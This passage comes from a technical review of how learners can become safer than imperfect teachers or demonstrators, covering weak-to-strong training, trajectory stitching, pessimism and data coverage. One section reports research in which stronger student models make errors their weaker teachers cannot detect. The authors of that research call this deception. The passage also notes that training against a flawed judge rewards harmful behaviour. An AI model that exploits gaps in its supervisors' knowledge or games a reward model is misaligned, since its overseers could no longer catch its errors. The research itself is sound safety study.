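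This source of improvement may shrink as models advance. Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and two models that overlook the same hazard cannot teach each other about it.

### Tests of fairness, robustness, privacy and harm

Few experiments measure safety instead of accuracy. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four related properties, mainly using a teacher with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million. For fairness, they compared how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women. They tested two kinds of robustness by measuring accuracy on text in unfamiliar styles and on text that an attacker had altered. For privacy, they gave a model the opening words of real emails and measured how much of the emails it reproduced.

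They trained the models in three ways: for accuracy alone, with an extra training term for the property in the teacher only, and with that term in both teacher and student. The table shows where they found the student improved on its teacher.

| Extra term for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar styles | Altered text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
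| Teacher and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

With ordinary training, the student was more robust than its teacher but no fairer. Robustness is a form of accuracy, so a more capable model has an advantage. Fairness in this sense is a separate goal, and the student became fairer only when its own training included that goal. That improvement may have come from the fairness term added to its training rather than from the student correcting its teacher.

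The student's larger size was a disadvantage for privacy. With ordinary training, it reproduced 45% of the tested email text, while its teacher reproduced 18%. When both models had privacy training, the student reproduced 26% and the teacher 14%. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so a student can leak more than its teacher even when it is more accurate.

The evidence on harmful content concerns how well models judge responses. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, trained students on weaker models' judgements of which of two responses was less harmful. In most student-teacher pairings, the student judged new responses more accurately than its teacher.

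### Will a student that knows what is safe act on it?

A model that can pick out the safer of two responses may still write a harmful one, especially if its training also rewards something else. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They added a second goal to the student's training, which rewarded either harmful judgements directly or helpfulness, and counted the cases that the student got wrong only with this goal. They then counted how many of these cases were within the student's knowledge but not the teacher's. A case was within a model's knowledge if, after training on correct labels, the model gave the right answer at least 75% confidence.

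In the first set of experiments, about a fifth or more of the new mistakes were of this kind, and with the weakest teacher the share sometimes exceeded half. The share grew as the gap between teacher and student widened. Results were similar when the team trained models on the probabilities the models gave to whole responses. This is closer to how a chatbot learns to behave, though the test still compared two ready-made responses.

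Yang and colleagues call this *deception* and suggest that students may detect where their teachers lack knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's labels are least reliable on cases outside its knowledge, so a competing goal can override them most easily there. The student may also never have been confident about those cases, because the team measured its knowledge on a separate copy trained on correct labels. Whatever the cause, the teacher would have difficulty detecting these mistakes.

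First training a model of intermediate size and then using it to teach the final student reduced the share of such mistakes but did not eliminate them. Training the student only on labels that were correct and confident did not help.

A developer could instead use the student only to judge other systems' behaviour. Burns and colleagues suggest consulting such a judge by hand or using it as a reward model to train another system. The second use is more demanding, because training for a high score favours any harmful behaviour that the judge wrongly rates highly. They did not test whether their students' judgement would stay accurate when used this way.

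## Can safe parts of unsafe trajectories be joined into a safe whole?

If a dataset records only actions, a learner can improve on its demonstrators only when their mistakes happen to be distributed in a way that helps it, or when it already has information they lack. If the dataset also records how unsafe each step was, the learner can follow the safe part of one trajectory and continue with the safe part of another. Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*, and it can produce behaviour safer than any single trajectory in the data.

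### Working backwards from the end

The standard method is *dynamic programming*, which starts at the end of the task and works back. Let V(s) be the lowest cost that the learner can still achieve from state s using only recorded actions. If action a leads from s to s′, then

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′), and V(s) is the lowest Q(s, a) among the recorded actions.

If chance affects which state comes next, the average of V over the possible next states replaces V(s′).

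In the two-stage robot example, demonstrator A takes the safe route at S and the hazardous one at M, and B does the reverse. At M, the safe route costs 0 and the hazardous route costs 1, so V(M) = 0. Both routes from S lead to M, so the total cost from S is 0 + V(M) = 0 by the safe route and 1 + V(M) = 1 by the hazardous one. The learner therefore takes the safe route at both stages, for a total cost of 0, although every recorded trajectory had a total cost of 1.

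The learner needed to know the cost of each step and that A and B both passed through M. It did not need to see a complete safe run or know who had taken which action. The method also scales well. With 20 stages and two routes at each, there are over a million complete paths, but the learner has to evaluate only 40 actions.

### When the trajectories never meet

Now suppose the data contain only two trajectories, and their routes from S lead to different places. A's safe route leads to M₁, where A then takes a hazardous route. B's hazardous route leads to M₂, where B then takes a safe one.

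| | Safe route at S | Hazardous route at S |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes lead to M | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| The routes lead to M₁ and M₂ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Working backwards now gives a cost of 1 whatever the robot does at S. There may be a safe route out of M₁, but nobody recorded it. The learner could guess that M₁ resembles M₂ and do there what B did at M₂. This works if the two places are alike, but at M₁ B's left turn might lead over a drop. Methods that learn from fixed data usually add *pessimism*, which means valuing an action at the low end of the values consistent with the data, so that the learner avoids such guesses.

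Real robots almost never return to exactly the same position and speed, so in practice every join depends on judging that two states are similar enough. A poor state description can make them look more similar than they are. Suppose two cars pass the same point before a bend, one at 30 km/h and the other at 80 km/h. If the data record position but not speed, a learner could join the fast car's approach to the slow car's gentle steering.

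Too much detail in the state can instead prevent a learner from joining safe parts. With a safety budget of 1, A reaches M with 1 left and B reaches M with 0 left. A learner that tracks its remaining budget and treats these as unrelated states will not join the two trajectories. But the routes from M don't depend on the remaining budget, and a learner that knows this can reuse B's safe step and calculate its own remaining budget.

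### Why asking for a safe total can fail

Some learners skip the backward calculation. During training, they learn to predict each action from the current state and the total that the trajectory went on to achieve. During use, an engineer enters a desirable total and the learner produces the actions that went with it in the data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse this approach for reward. With unlimited data, a learner that has been given a target total g chooses actions with probability

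π(a|s, g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s, a) / P(g|s),

where β(a|s) is how often the demonstrators took action a in state s, P(g|s, a) is how often trajectories with that action reached the total g, and P(g|s) is how often all trajectories through s did.

The same formula applies to cost. Every trajectory from S had a total cost of 1, so if an engineer asks the two-stage robot for a total cost of 0, P(0|S, safe) and P(0|S, hazardous) are both 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. A neural network will still output an action, but no training example matches the request.

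Asking for a total cost of 1 works, but it only reproduces A or B. The learner picks either route at S with equal probability, then subtracts the cost so far from the target, as these methods normally do. If it took the safe route, the remaining target is 1, and the only trajectory with that remaining cost took the hazardous route at M, so the learner does too. If it took the hazardous route, the remaining target is 0 and it takes the safe route at M. The total is always 1, so the learner avoids the cost of 2 that a plain clone sometimes incurs but never achieves 0.

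An engineer could instead reset the target to 0 at M, which would lower the expected cost to 1/2. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a similar example in which no choice of targets makes the learner take the best path more than half the time. If the learner also considers its earlier steps, even the reset fails, because no robot in the data took the safe route at S and then had a remaining cost of 0.

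To test whether neural networks could fill this gap by extrapolating, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a wall to a goal. In one dataset, some paths led from the start to an area that other paths crossed on their way to the goal. A simple network given a high target return joined the two kinds of path almost as well as dynamic programming did. The *Decision Transformer*, a widely used model that conditions on recent history, failed completely. The simple network also failed when the team added paths that led from the start in another direction. It had succeeded earlier by doing what was common in the data, with little help from the target return.

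### Lucky runs and rare runs

A target total can also mislead a learner when chance affects the outcome. Suppose one route always costs 0.1, while another costs 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. If an engineer asks for a total cost of 0, the learner always takes the second route, because only that route has ever produced such a total. Its average cost is 0.9, nine times that of the first route.

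Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this approach does work under three conditions. A share of at least α of the recorded trajectories must achieve the target, each action must have its usual result except with probability ε, and the learner must update the target correctly as it goes. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner then falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

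If nothing happens by chance, ε is 0 and so is the shortfall. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With ten steps, a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step and 1% of trajectories achieving the target, the bound on the shortfall is 10.2, more than the highest possible return of 10.

Fully safe trajectories may also be extremely rare. If demonstrators choose the safe route half the time at each of 20 independent stages, about one trajectory in a million is safe throughout. A learner that relies on trajectories with a total cost of 0 needs one of these in its data, whereas dynamic programming only needs the data to include the safe route at each stage, even if those routes come from different trajectories.

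Dynamic programming can also go wrong when neural networks estimate the values, because it builds each estimate on other estimates and errors can spread. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests on a simulated hand manipulating a pen, the Decision Transformer did better than the more stable of two dynamic-programming methods when there were only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, dynamic programming's performance recovered. Asking for a target total is therefore most useful when there is little data but it already contains good runs, and in that case the learner has the least need to stitch.

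### Simulating the missing trajectories

If no recorded trajectory achieves the desired total, a learner can try to create one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and the reward that follow an action.
2. Clone the demonstrators, and let the clone act inside the dynamics model to produce simulated trajectories.
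3. Keep the simulated trajectories whose predicted return is higher than any in the original data.
4. Train a learner on those trajectories to produce actions that match a target return.

For the two-stage robot, a quarter of the clone's simulated runs would take the safe route twice. Keeping those runs supplies the missing examples with a total cost of 0. Safe runs would still be rare over many stages, and a clone would need about a million attempts to cross 20 stages safely, but simulated attempts put nobody at risk. If the routes lead to M₁ and M₂ instead, the dynamics model has to predict the result of an action that nobody took at M₁, so the simulation is again a guess.

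Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a maze. Half of the recorded trajectories reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half started along a shorter route but stopped before the goal. The best recorded return was 71.8 and the average was 40.7. Their learner averaged 91.5, while the Decision Transformer scored 57.2 and a policy cloned from the top 10% of trajectories scored 54.0. A method combining a dynamics model with dynamic programming averaged 77.9, but its results varied widely between training runs.

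They also used three simulated robot-arm tasks in which some trajectories showed only the first half of the task, such as opening a drawer, and others only the second, such as grasping the object inside. The method completed between 48% and 68% of attempts, and the Decision Transformer completed none. On one task, a clone completed 7% of attempts compared with the method's 48%, but on another it was only 7 percentage points behind.

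These experiments measured task success. The third step would be harder for safety, because choosing the runs with the best predictions also favours runs that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Suppose one simulated run in a thousand is safe, and the model wrongly predicts no cost for one unsafe run in a hundred. Then about ten of every eleven runs that the filter keeps are unsafe. Checking the selected runs in a more accurate simulator would help, if one exists.

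Another remedy keeps the original trajectories but changes their labels. Zhou and colleagues describe work that replaces recorded returns with higher estimates. For example, A's safe step at S could be labeled with a total cost of 0, the lowest possible after that step according to dynamic programming, instead of the 1 that A went on to incur. The request for 0 would then match an example, although the new label is only as reliable as the estimate.

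### A test with the safe trajectories removed

Most experiments on stitching measure reward, but Ni, You and colleagues (2026) measured safety in *CORMA*. They used 12 simulated tasks in which a robot follows a circle, reaches a goal, pushes an object or presses buttons. Three tasks had two safety budgets, one for collisions or crossing a boundary and one for high speed. The other nine added a third budget, for low speed. The team removed every trajectory that met all the target budgets at once, so that no learner could succeed by copying a complete safe run.

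All four learners in the comparison choose actions to match a target return and the remaining budgets. The baseline, the simplest of them, is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If its target return is too high for the budgets, it tends to pursue the return and exceed them. CORMA therefore sets the target with several small networks, one for each budget. Each trains on trajectories that had a high return and a low cost for its own budget, and learns what return is realistic within that budget. Another network weights and combines their predictions into a single target. CORMA also replaces the Transformer with Mamba, a network that handles long sequences with less computation. Each of the other two learners has only one of these changes.

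Ni and colleagues scored each learner by dividing each cost by its budget and taking the highest result. A score of 1 or less means the learner met every budget.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba only | Budget networks only | CORMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle (two budgets) | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Car, circle (two budgets) | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| Drone, circle (two budgets) | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
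| Ball, circle | 2.04 | 1.94 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Car, circle | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Drone, circle | 2.16 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Point robot, buttons | 2.04 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Car, buttons | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Point robot, goal | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| Car, goal | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Point robot, pushing | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Car, pushing | 1.78 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
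| **Average** | **1.52** | **1.27** | **1.11** | **0.97** |
| **Tasks within budget** | **1** | **0** | **5** | **12** |

Only CORMA met the budgets on all 12 tasks, and it earned about as much reward as the other three learners. Its average reward was 80.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, while theirs ranged from 78.9 to 80.4. The budget networks made the larger difference, lowering the average score by 0.41 with a Transformer and 0.30 with Mamba.

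This is good evidence that a learner can be safe when no complete trajectory in its data was. It is weaker evidence of stitching, because the filter removed only trajectories that met all the budgets. The data could still include runs that were too fast but had no collisions, slow runs with collisions, and runs that narrowly missed a budget. And if some demonstrators drove too fast and others too slowly, a learner could meet both limits by driving at a speed in between, without joining any parts of their trajectories.

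The training data may explain how CORMA succeeds with a type of model that Brandfonbrener and colleagues show cannot stitch in general. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the data could still include trajectories that met each budget separately, so CORMA only had to extrapolate to a new combination of budgets. The two-stage robot has one budget, and none of its trajectories meets a limit of 0.

The experiment also depended on information that real systems may lack. The simulator labelled every cost in the data and kept reporting costs while the robot acted, so the learner could update its remaining budgets. Costs were only 2% to 7% below the limit. In a separate test with the safe trajectories left in, CORMA exceeded a budget in 4 of 15 cases with three budgets, by up to 9%. The stitching test included no learner based on dynamic programming, which in theory is the method best suited to stitching.

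### Following the best demonstrator in each state

A learner with access to the demonstrators themselves can fill gaps that a fixed dataset leaves. Cheng and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called MAMBA, which is unrelated to the network in CORMA. In each training round, the learner acts until a randomly chosen moment, when one of the demonstrators takes over and finishes the run. From many such runs, the algorithm estimates how well each demonstrator does from each state, and adjusts the learner towards actions that lead to states where at least one demonstrator does well.

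This could solve the problem of M₁ and M₂. The learner would take the safe route to M₁ and hand over to B. If B found a safe way out, the learner would have the information the original data lacked.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy that follows the best demonstrator for the current state does at least as well as every demonstrator from every state, because it switches only when another demonstrator would do better from there. But if one demonstrator is best everywhere, this policy copies that demonstrator, mistakes included. They prefer as their standard a policy that looks one step ahead, which has the same guarantee and can also improve on a single demonstrator. Neither policy is always better. In one of their examples, following the best demonstrator reaches the optimum while looking one step ahead earns only 3/4, and changing a few rewards reverses the order.

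The guarantees assume the values are known exactly. In practice, the learner must estimate them well for every demonstrator, since overestimating even one demonstrator's values can lead it to the wrong states. Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks, using partly trained programs as demonstrators. Adding demonstrators weaker than the best one improved the results. The benefit was smaller on the more complex tasks, where the learner had to estimate values for more demonstrators from the same number of runs.

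The tests measured reward, but the algorithm could reduce cost in the same way if someone can collect the runs safely. The learner has to act before it is competent, and the demonstrators have to take over in situations they might never have got into themselves. Each training round used 8 runs on the simpler tasks and 256 on the harder ones. These runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a real ship, a pilot would have to take over from a partly trained program hundreds of times.

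### Are better trajectories or more varied ones more useful?

Unlike copying, which benefits from good demonstrations, stitching may benefit more from varied ones, because a poor trajectory can contain a good step that the others lack. van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, studied this in factory scheduling, where a program assigns jobs to machines to finish them all as early as possible.

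They trained the same learner on schedules from four sources: simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm that improves schedules by trial and selection, both of these together, and random choices. The learner estimated the value of each assignment by dynamic programming, with a penalty on assignments missing from the data. They measured coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs in each dataset, relative to the number in the dispatching-rule dataset. The gaps in the table show how much longer a schedule took than the best known one.

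| Source of the data | Coverage | Best source's gap | Learner's gap | Learner's gap, best of 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.0 | 14.1% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 6.7% | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Both | 4.0 | 6.7% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 28.2% | 10.7% | 5.9% |

The learner trained on random schedules, which were the worst, performed best. A learner that only copied those schedules had a gap of 21.9%, so most of the improvement came from estimating values rather than copying. The learner trained on the genetic algorithm's schedules beat the algorithm only when it produced 100 schedules and kept the best. This is easy when planning a factory's work but impossible for a car that is already moving.

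Across these datasets and some further mixtures, greater coverage went with smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.95), while the quality of the schedules was not significantly related to the results. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to two features of scheduling. Each step's reward shows exactly how much that step delayed the finish, and every run has the same number of steps, so even random choices lead through every stage.

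They tested this explanation by removing each feature in turn. When every run had a 10% chance of ending at each step, the gap after training on random data rose from 11.6% to 39.1%, against 27.4% with the dispatching rules. Dangerous tasks often have this problem, because an accident ends the run. If one step in ten ends in a crash, only about 12% of runs get past step 20, so the data contain little about how to act safely after that.

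When the team replaced the exact rewards with a flat penalty of 1 for any delay, random data went from the best source to the worst, with a gap of 20.5%. Safety records that count a scratch and a serious collision as one incident each could mislead a learner in a similar way. Random schedules are also easy to collect because a computer can generate them without carrying them out, but random driving would cause the accidents that the learner is supposed to prevent.

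## What must the data cover for safe behaviour to be recoverable?

A learner can join safe steps from different trajectories only if the dataset contains those steps. Van Remmerden and colleagues measured coverage by counting distinct state-action pairs, but a dataset can contain many pairs and still lack the few that a safe policy needs. Theorists therefore usually measure coverage relative to a *target policy*, a policy that the learner could aim to match.

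### The concentrability coefficient

Let ρ(s, a) be the target policy's occupancy measure, and let μ(s, a) be the corresponding share of the recorded steps. The *concentrability coefficient* is

C = the largest value of ρ(s, a) / μ(s, a)

over all the state-action pairs that the target policy visits.

In the two-stage robot example, the target takes the safe route at both S and M, so each safe action makes up half of its steps. In the data from A and B, each makes up a quarter of the steps, so C is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. If only 1% of the recorded actions at each stage were safe, each safe action would make up 0.5% of the data and C would be 100. If the safe action never appeared at one of the stages, C would be infinite.

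With a coefficient of C, a share 1/C of the data looks as if the target policy had produced it. The lowest possible value is 1, when all the data match the target. If the demonstrators act unsafely on 90% of their steps, a policy that never acts unsafely must have a coefficient of at least 10, because only the safe 10% of the data can match its behaviour.

Many early guarantees required a low coefficient for every possible policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, point out that this requires data on actions no satisfactory policy would take. For example, a car's training data would have to include every kind of crash. Their own approach requires the data to cover only the target policy. So if the robot could also roll off a ledge at M, but no demonstrator ever did this, the safe policy's coefficient would still be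 2.

Covering each of the target's steps is also much easier than covering its whole trajectories. C is only 2 even though no trajectory from A or B is safe throughout. C is still 2 in the 20-stage version of the task, where about one in a million trajectories is fully safe. But C is infinite if A's safe route leads to M₁, where nobody recorded a safe way out.

### How pessimism works

Suppose a learner picks the action with the lowest incident rate in the data. One route has ten incidents in 1,000 records, a rate of 0.01. Another has a single record and no incident. The learner would choose the second route because of one lucky run.

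Demonstrators who usually choose well leave little data on the alternatives, and a rarely tried alternative can look better by chance. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve this. For any dataset size of 500 records or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which the best action makes up at least 90% of the data, but choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

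A pessimistic learner adds a penalty to the cost of each action (or subtracts one from its reward), which shrinks as the number of records grows. For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b = √(log(2k/δ) / 2n),

where k is the number of available actions, n is the number of records of this one, and δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is off by more than its penalty. With two routes and δ = 5%, the penalties are 0.047 for the first route and 1.48 for the second. The pessimistic costs are then 0.057 and 1.48, so the learner picks the familiar route. It would switch to the other one after about 680 records without an incident.

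When there are several decisions in a row, the learner combines these penalties with dynamic programming:

1. It counts how often each action appears in each state.
2. From those records, it estimates the action's cost and where the action leads.
3. It adds a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the count.
4. It works backwards as before, using the penalised costs.

As long as every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, the learner never underestimates the cost of the policy it ends up with. Apart from a small term that vanishes with more computation, it also satisfies

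learner's cost ≤ target's cost + 2 × (expected sum of the penalties along the target's path).

The factor of 2 arises because estimation error and the penalty can each make the target look worse than it is. The learner's own policy looks at least as good as the target. The data need not cover actions that the target never takes, because penalties on those actions don't appear in the formula.

In the two-stage robot example, suppose the learner must allow for routes that are only sometimes hazardous, so one record of a route is not enough. The target costs 0 and the demonstrators cost 1, so the learner is sure to beat them once the penalties on the two safe actions add up to less than 1/2. With the same kind of penalty for all four actions and a 5% chance of error, this takes 41 records of the safe action at each stage. Collecting them takes about 82 trajectories if half the recorded actions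 are safe and 4,100 if 1% are, and no amount of data is enough if none are.

### How much data does it take?

For the general case, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the learner's expected shortfall against the target is at most about

√(SC / ((1 − γ)⁵N)),

where S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it gives the rate of improvement but not an exact sample size. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data, and going from C = 2 to C = 100 takes 50 times as much.

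They also prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. However cleverly it uses the data, its worst-case shortfall is at least about

√(S(C − 1) / ((1 − γ)³N)) + S / ((1 − γ)²N).

The second term remains even if the data come entirely from the target policy, because a limited sample will miss some states. When C is well above 1, the upper and lower bounds on the data needed grow at the same rate with S and C, so any method needs more data when coverage is poor. The bounds differ widely for long tasks. If 100 steps matter, the upper bound is about 10,000 times the lower one, though Rashidinejad and colleagues believe a more refined penalty would close this gap.

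Pessimism can also succeed where a majority vote fails. If the demonstrators face one repeated decision and choose the best action more than half the time, the expected loss from taking their most common action shrinks exponentially with more data. But with two or more states, the vote repeats any mistake that most demonstrators make in one of them. For any C between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which the vote's expected loss never falls below C − 1. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards 0 in the same case, because it uses the recorded outcomes as well as the actions.

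### The target need not be the safest policy

The inequality for pessimism holds for any target policy, so the data don't have to cover the safest one. Suppose the robot must also cross a third stage, where both A and B take the hazardous route. Each now has a total cost of 2. A policy that is safe at all three stages has an infinite coefficient, because neither demonstrator took the safe route at the third stage. But a policy that is safe at S and M and hazardous at the third stage has a total cost of 1 and a coefficient of 2. A learner that matches this policy is safer than both demonstrators, even though it still runs into a hazard every time.

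Engineers don't have to identify such a policy in advance. The guarantee holds for all possible targets at once, so the learner will do about as well as whichever one best combines low cost with good coverage. Rashidinejad and colleagues add that the target can leave the covered area for a small share of its steps, though this adds some loss. The added loss could be serious if those steps are the dangerous ones.

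### Why a safety budget makes the problem harder

Developers often ask for the highest reward within a safety budget instead of the lowest possible cost, and this changes what the data must cover.

The usual method trains the learner to maximise reward minus a weighted safety cost. It raises the weight when the policy's cost exceeds a set limit and lowers it when the cost is below that limit, so the learner has to estimate the cost of its current policy. Early in training, that policy may speed through places where no demonstrator did, and the data contain little about the cost of doing so. If the learner underestimates the cost, it lowers the weight when it should raise it. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) therefore requires the data to cover every candidate policy, including those the learner will later abandon.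 Pessimism doesn't remove this difficulty, because exaggerating the cost of unfamiliar policies can push the weight too high.

Later work needs the data to cover only one optimal policy, meaning one with the highest reward among those within budget. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, achieve this by assuming that a short list of known features determines how the world behaves. Ko and colleagues drop that assumption. Other methods had already worked with partial coverage, but they required either an impractical computation or knowledge of the exact probabilities from which the data were drawn.

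Ko and colleagues' algorithm searches for weights on the recorded steps instead of evaluating one policy after another. With data from A and B, giving each safe step a weight of 2 and each hazardous step a weight of 0 reproduces how often the safe policy visits each state and action. The weighted average cost is then 0, which the learner can calculate without running the policy. Under the weights, the robot must arrive at each place as often as its earlier steps would take it there. The algorithm also caps the largest weight, which is the concentrability coefficient.

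Restated for costs, their guarantee is that the learner's average reward per step is within ε of the optimal policy's, and that its average cost per step exceeds each limit by at most ε. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and ε is roughly proportional to

C × √(log(K/δ) / n),

where n is the number of recorded steps and K grows with the number of policies, weights and value functions that the learner can choose from. The data required are therefore proportional to C²/ε². Going from C = 2 to C = 100 takes 2,500 times as much data by this bound, compared with 50 times in Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound for problems without a budget.

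The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The data cover an optimal policy, and the engineer knows an upper limit on its coefficient.
- At least one policy stays within every limit with some margin to spare. The smaller the margin, the weaker the guarantee.
- The learner's set of possible weights includes the right ones for the optimal policy.
- The learner's value functions can represent the reward and cost of every policy it might consider, not just the optimal one.

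An engineer can seldom verify the first of these assumptions, because the coefficient depends on which states a still unknown policy would visit. The last is also demanding. Without it, Ko and colleagues give an example where the algorithm can settle on a policy that earns nothing, even though its functions can represent the optimal policy and its values. Such assumptions are hard to avoid. Hong and colleagues cite a proof by Foster and colleagues that efficient learning requires more than good coverage and value functions that can represent the right answers.

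Setting a cost budget also weakens the advantage of not needing data that cover the safest policy. Without a budget, Ko and colleagues' method can compete with any policy the data cover, but with a budget they prove their result only for an optimal policy. If that policy takes a short cut missing from the data, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the data thoroughly cover a slower route that is also within budget. Hong and colleagues' method can compete with other policies under a budget, but the amount of data required then grows as 1/ε⁴, and the data must still cover every candidate policy. A developer who cares only about safety can avoid the problem by treating cost as negative reward and setting no budget, but the resulting robot may do nothing.

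### What "near-feasible" permits

Theorists call a policy *feasible* if it stays within its limits and *near-feasible* if it may exceed them by up to ε. Whether ε is a small excess depends on the limit. Ignoring the discount factor, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step. If ε is 0.01, a near-feasible policy may reach 0.035 per step, or 35 in total, which is 40% over the limit. Reducing ε to 0.001, which would lower the permitted total to 26, would take 100 times as much data. If the limit is 0, a near-feasible policy may still cause some harm.

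The limit also applies only to expected cost. Ko and colleagues' algorithm ends by randomly picking one policy from its training rounds and following it for the whole run. Half of those policies could cost 0 and the other half 50, and the expected cost would still meet a limit of 25.

One remedy for the overshoot is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. Hong and colleagues prove that, with their algorithm, a slightly stricter limit produces a policy whose expected cost is within the real limit, without changing how the data requirement scales with ε. This helps only if some policy can meet the stricter limit.

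Ko and colleagues tested a practical version on eight simulated tasks, such as making a car follow a circle. Their method stayed within the cost limit on every task, with an average cost of 0.30 times the limit. But on three of the tasks, their learner earned near-zero or negative reward, so part of its safety came from failing to do the task. A policy cloned from only the safe trajectories also stayed within the limit on average, at 0.82, and earned more reward (0.52 against 0.30 for their method). The experiment did not vary how well the data covered a safe policy, so it doesn't test the main advantage claimed in the theory.

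### Two worlds that produce the same data

When the coefficient is infinite, more data of the same kind cannot help. Suppose every demonstrator who reached M₁ took a middle route with a cost of 1, and nobody tried the routes to the left and right. In one world, the left route leads to the exit at no cost and the right route leads over a drop, with a cost of 100. In another, the two are reversed. The learner can assign the right cost to a fall but cannot determine which route leads to one, because both worlds produce the same data however long the demonstrators continue.

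An algorithm that sees only this data must behave in the same way in both worlds. Let p be its probability of going left and q its probability of going right. Its expected cost is

- 100q + (1 − p − q) in the first world, and
- 100p + (1 − p − q) in the second.

The average of these is 1 + 49(p + q), so the cost in at least one of the worlds is at least that high. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a cost below the demonstrators' 1. Any chance of leaving the middle route raises the worst-case cost, so a pessimistic learner, which stays on that route, achieves the lowest worst-case cost possible.

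This conclusion depends on how bad the unseen routes could be. If the wrong route had a cost of 1, the same as the middle one, a learner that chose between left and right at random would have an expected cost of 1/2 in both worlds. It would be safer than the demonstrators without knowing which route was safe. Trying unfamiliar actions is reasonable when they cannot be much worse than familiar ones, but in many safety problems they can be much worse.

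The same situation can arise by chance even when the coefficient is finite. If 1% of the demonstrators at M₁ take a safe route, a sample of 100 records there has a 37% chance of missing it. With 500 records, the chance falls below 1%.

### What can stand in for missing data

A learner needs information from outside the data to choose correctly between the two worlds. An engineer might supply a model of the environment, such as a map that shows the drop. The learner can then work out where each route leads, even if nobody has taken it. But as with simulated trajectories, the route that looks safest can be one that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

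Data on some actions can help evaluate others that no demonstrator tried, if the actions share features. Suppose the penalty for a turn is the sum of one amount for speed and another for load. If a fast, loaded turn has a penalty of 5 and a fast, empty one has a penalty of 3, the load adds 2. If a slow, loaded turn has a penalty of 2, a slow, empty one must have a penalty of 0, although no demonstrator tried it. Hong and Tewari assume a similar structure, in which rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are weighted sums of known features. The data then only need to cover the target's average features, instead of each of its actions. But if speed and load interact, the calculation can be badly wrong, and the data may not reveal the error. Adding features makes the description more accurate but requires more data. In their main guarantee, the amount needed grows with the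 cube of the number of features.

Neural networks generalise less explicitly, for example by treating M₁ like other junctions in the data, so the engineer has no written assumption to check.

The robot could find out which world it is in by making a single new trip to the left, but with no other information, that trip has a 50% chance of ending in a fall. It would be safer to ask someone who knows the junction or to send a cheap drone first.

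### Hazards that good coverage can hide

A dataset can cover every action of the target policy and still be misleading about its safety, partly because some accidents are rare. Suppose an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses. A set of 1,000 records of that action has a 90% chance of containing no disasters. If the disaster has a cost of 10,000, the action's expected cost is 1 per use, as bad as the robot's hazardous route, but the data will probably show a cost of zero.

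Pessimism can account for this if the engineer states how bad the worst outcome could be, because Rashidinejad and colleagues' penalty for a sequence of decisions is proportional to the largest possible total. If that total is 10,000 times larger, the learner needs 100 million times as many records to keep the penalty the same size. With less data, it would have to treat even familiar actions as suspect. The records may also leave out the worst cases, since a ship's log can be lost when the ship sinks.

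Hidden variables cause a different problem, because they can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose drivers at a blind junction can see a mirror that the recording system doesn't capture. They drive straight through when the road is clear, which is 90% of the time, and wait otherwise. Out of 1,000 visits, the data show 900 fast crossings and 100 waits, all without an accident. Both actions look equally safe, but a pessimistic learner penalises the fast one less because it has more records. The learner will therefore always drive through, and will meet traffic on one visit in ten. If the recorded state included the mirror, the data would contain no examples of driving through when the road is occupied.

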